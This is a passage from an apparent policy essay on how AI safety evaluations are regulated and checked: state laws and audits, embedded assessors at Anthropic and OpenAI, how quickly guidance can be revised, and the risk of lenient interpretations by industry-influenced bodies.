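| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws specifies which thresholds a developer should adopt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. They expect this approach to produce evidence for better laws later, and note that California will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

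California's law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and to comply with what they publish. If a developer wrote NIST's uplift guidance into its framework, the state could therefore enforce it. A developer that disagrees with the guidance can describe its approach in general terms, so this is a weak form of "comply or explain".

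The penalties are small by European standards. New York's law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU could fine a developer with $100 billion in revenue up to $3 billion, 3,000 times as much. New York's fine alone would cost a developer very little, though the developer would also have to explain the violation to customers and journalists.

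Illinois may matter more for consistency because auditors need a standard to audit against. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, companies with vague frameworks will pass most easily. Auditors could instead check whether the company's tests match published guidance, which could do for that guidance what accounting firms did for agenda decisions. Their approach will probably depend on how the state defines the audit and what guidance exists by 2028.

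### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have given outside evaluators access before any law required it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now have access similar to employees'. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

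Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. Like those examiners, embedded assessors can see what outsiders cannot, including the prompts, tools and hours behind a score. But they lack the examiners' enforcement power. A bank that annoys its examiner has to worry about the next violation, as Parrillo's interviewees explained, whereas METR can only publish its criticism. The companies also chose their assessors and agreed to the terms. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

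METR is unusual in working inside both companies. If both gave it enough access, it could see how much effort each puts into elicitation and whether they describe similar evidence in similar terms. Confidentiality may stop it from publishing a direct comparison, but it could tell a central body which questions the two companies answer differently. An opinion on those questions would be more useful than one on points everyone agrees on.

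Governments might also place assessors inside AI companies. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, and the European AI Office has called a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Assessors from the Office could have the power to compel companies to cooperate, which METR lacks, but companies might be more guarded with them.

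### Guidance that can change quickly

The main argument for leaving AI testing to non-binding guidance is speed. The European AI standards are well behind schedule. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, and companies must sign each new version for it to apply to them. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework in about six months. At that pace, it would issue twenty in the two years that can pass between reviews of the Code. A body that issued short opinions could respond within weeks when a test became too easy for a new model.

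Revising guidance quickly also causes problems. Researchers can't change the definition of a novice halfway through an uplift study with hundreds of participants. If developers finish their studies at different times, frequent revisions would also leave them using different versions, and their results would be harder to compare than if they had all kept an outdated one. The body could reduce this problem by revising on fixed dates and asking developers to name the version they used. When it replaces a test, it could run a few models on both the old and new tests, so that readers can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

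### The risk of lenient readings

A body that can't compel developers needs their cooperation, which gives them influence over what it recommends. Suppose five developers would accept at most one, two, three, four and six weeks of elicitation, respectively. If the body wants all five to follow its opinion, it can recommend only one week. If it recommends three weeks, the two developers willing to test least won't follow it. Since people tend to judge guidance by how many follow it, the body will be tempted to recommend one week.

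The Taskforce is vulnerable to this because its members are the companies that have to apply the interpretation. They have more technical staff than the AI Office and know their own models better. A company that dislikes the direction of a discussion can also leave. The public sees only short summaries, so it can't tell whether a recommendation got weaker between the first draft and the last.

The Office's view on marginal-risk clauses is some evidence against this worry. A developer that wanted freedom to match its rivals would not have asked for "exceptional circumstances". But the Office stated a general principle, which companies can accept without giving up much. A better test will be whether it defines the exceptions narrowly enough to stop a company from using its clause.

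Excluding developers would probably make the guidance worse, since much of the knowledge about elicitation comes from them. It seems better to let them comment but not decide, and to publish their comments, as the accounting committee does. AISI and NIST could draft the technical parts, and the Scientific Panel could check for passages that favor the companies that proposed them.

Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Developers would have to disclose their choices but could choose freely. This would avoid arguments over how strict an opinion should be and make it harder for a company to hide a lenient choice in a technical report. The taxonomy alone wouldn't make developers test alike, but a central body could use the disclosures to see where their practices differ and which differences change the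 conclusion about safety.
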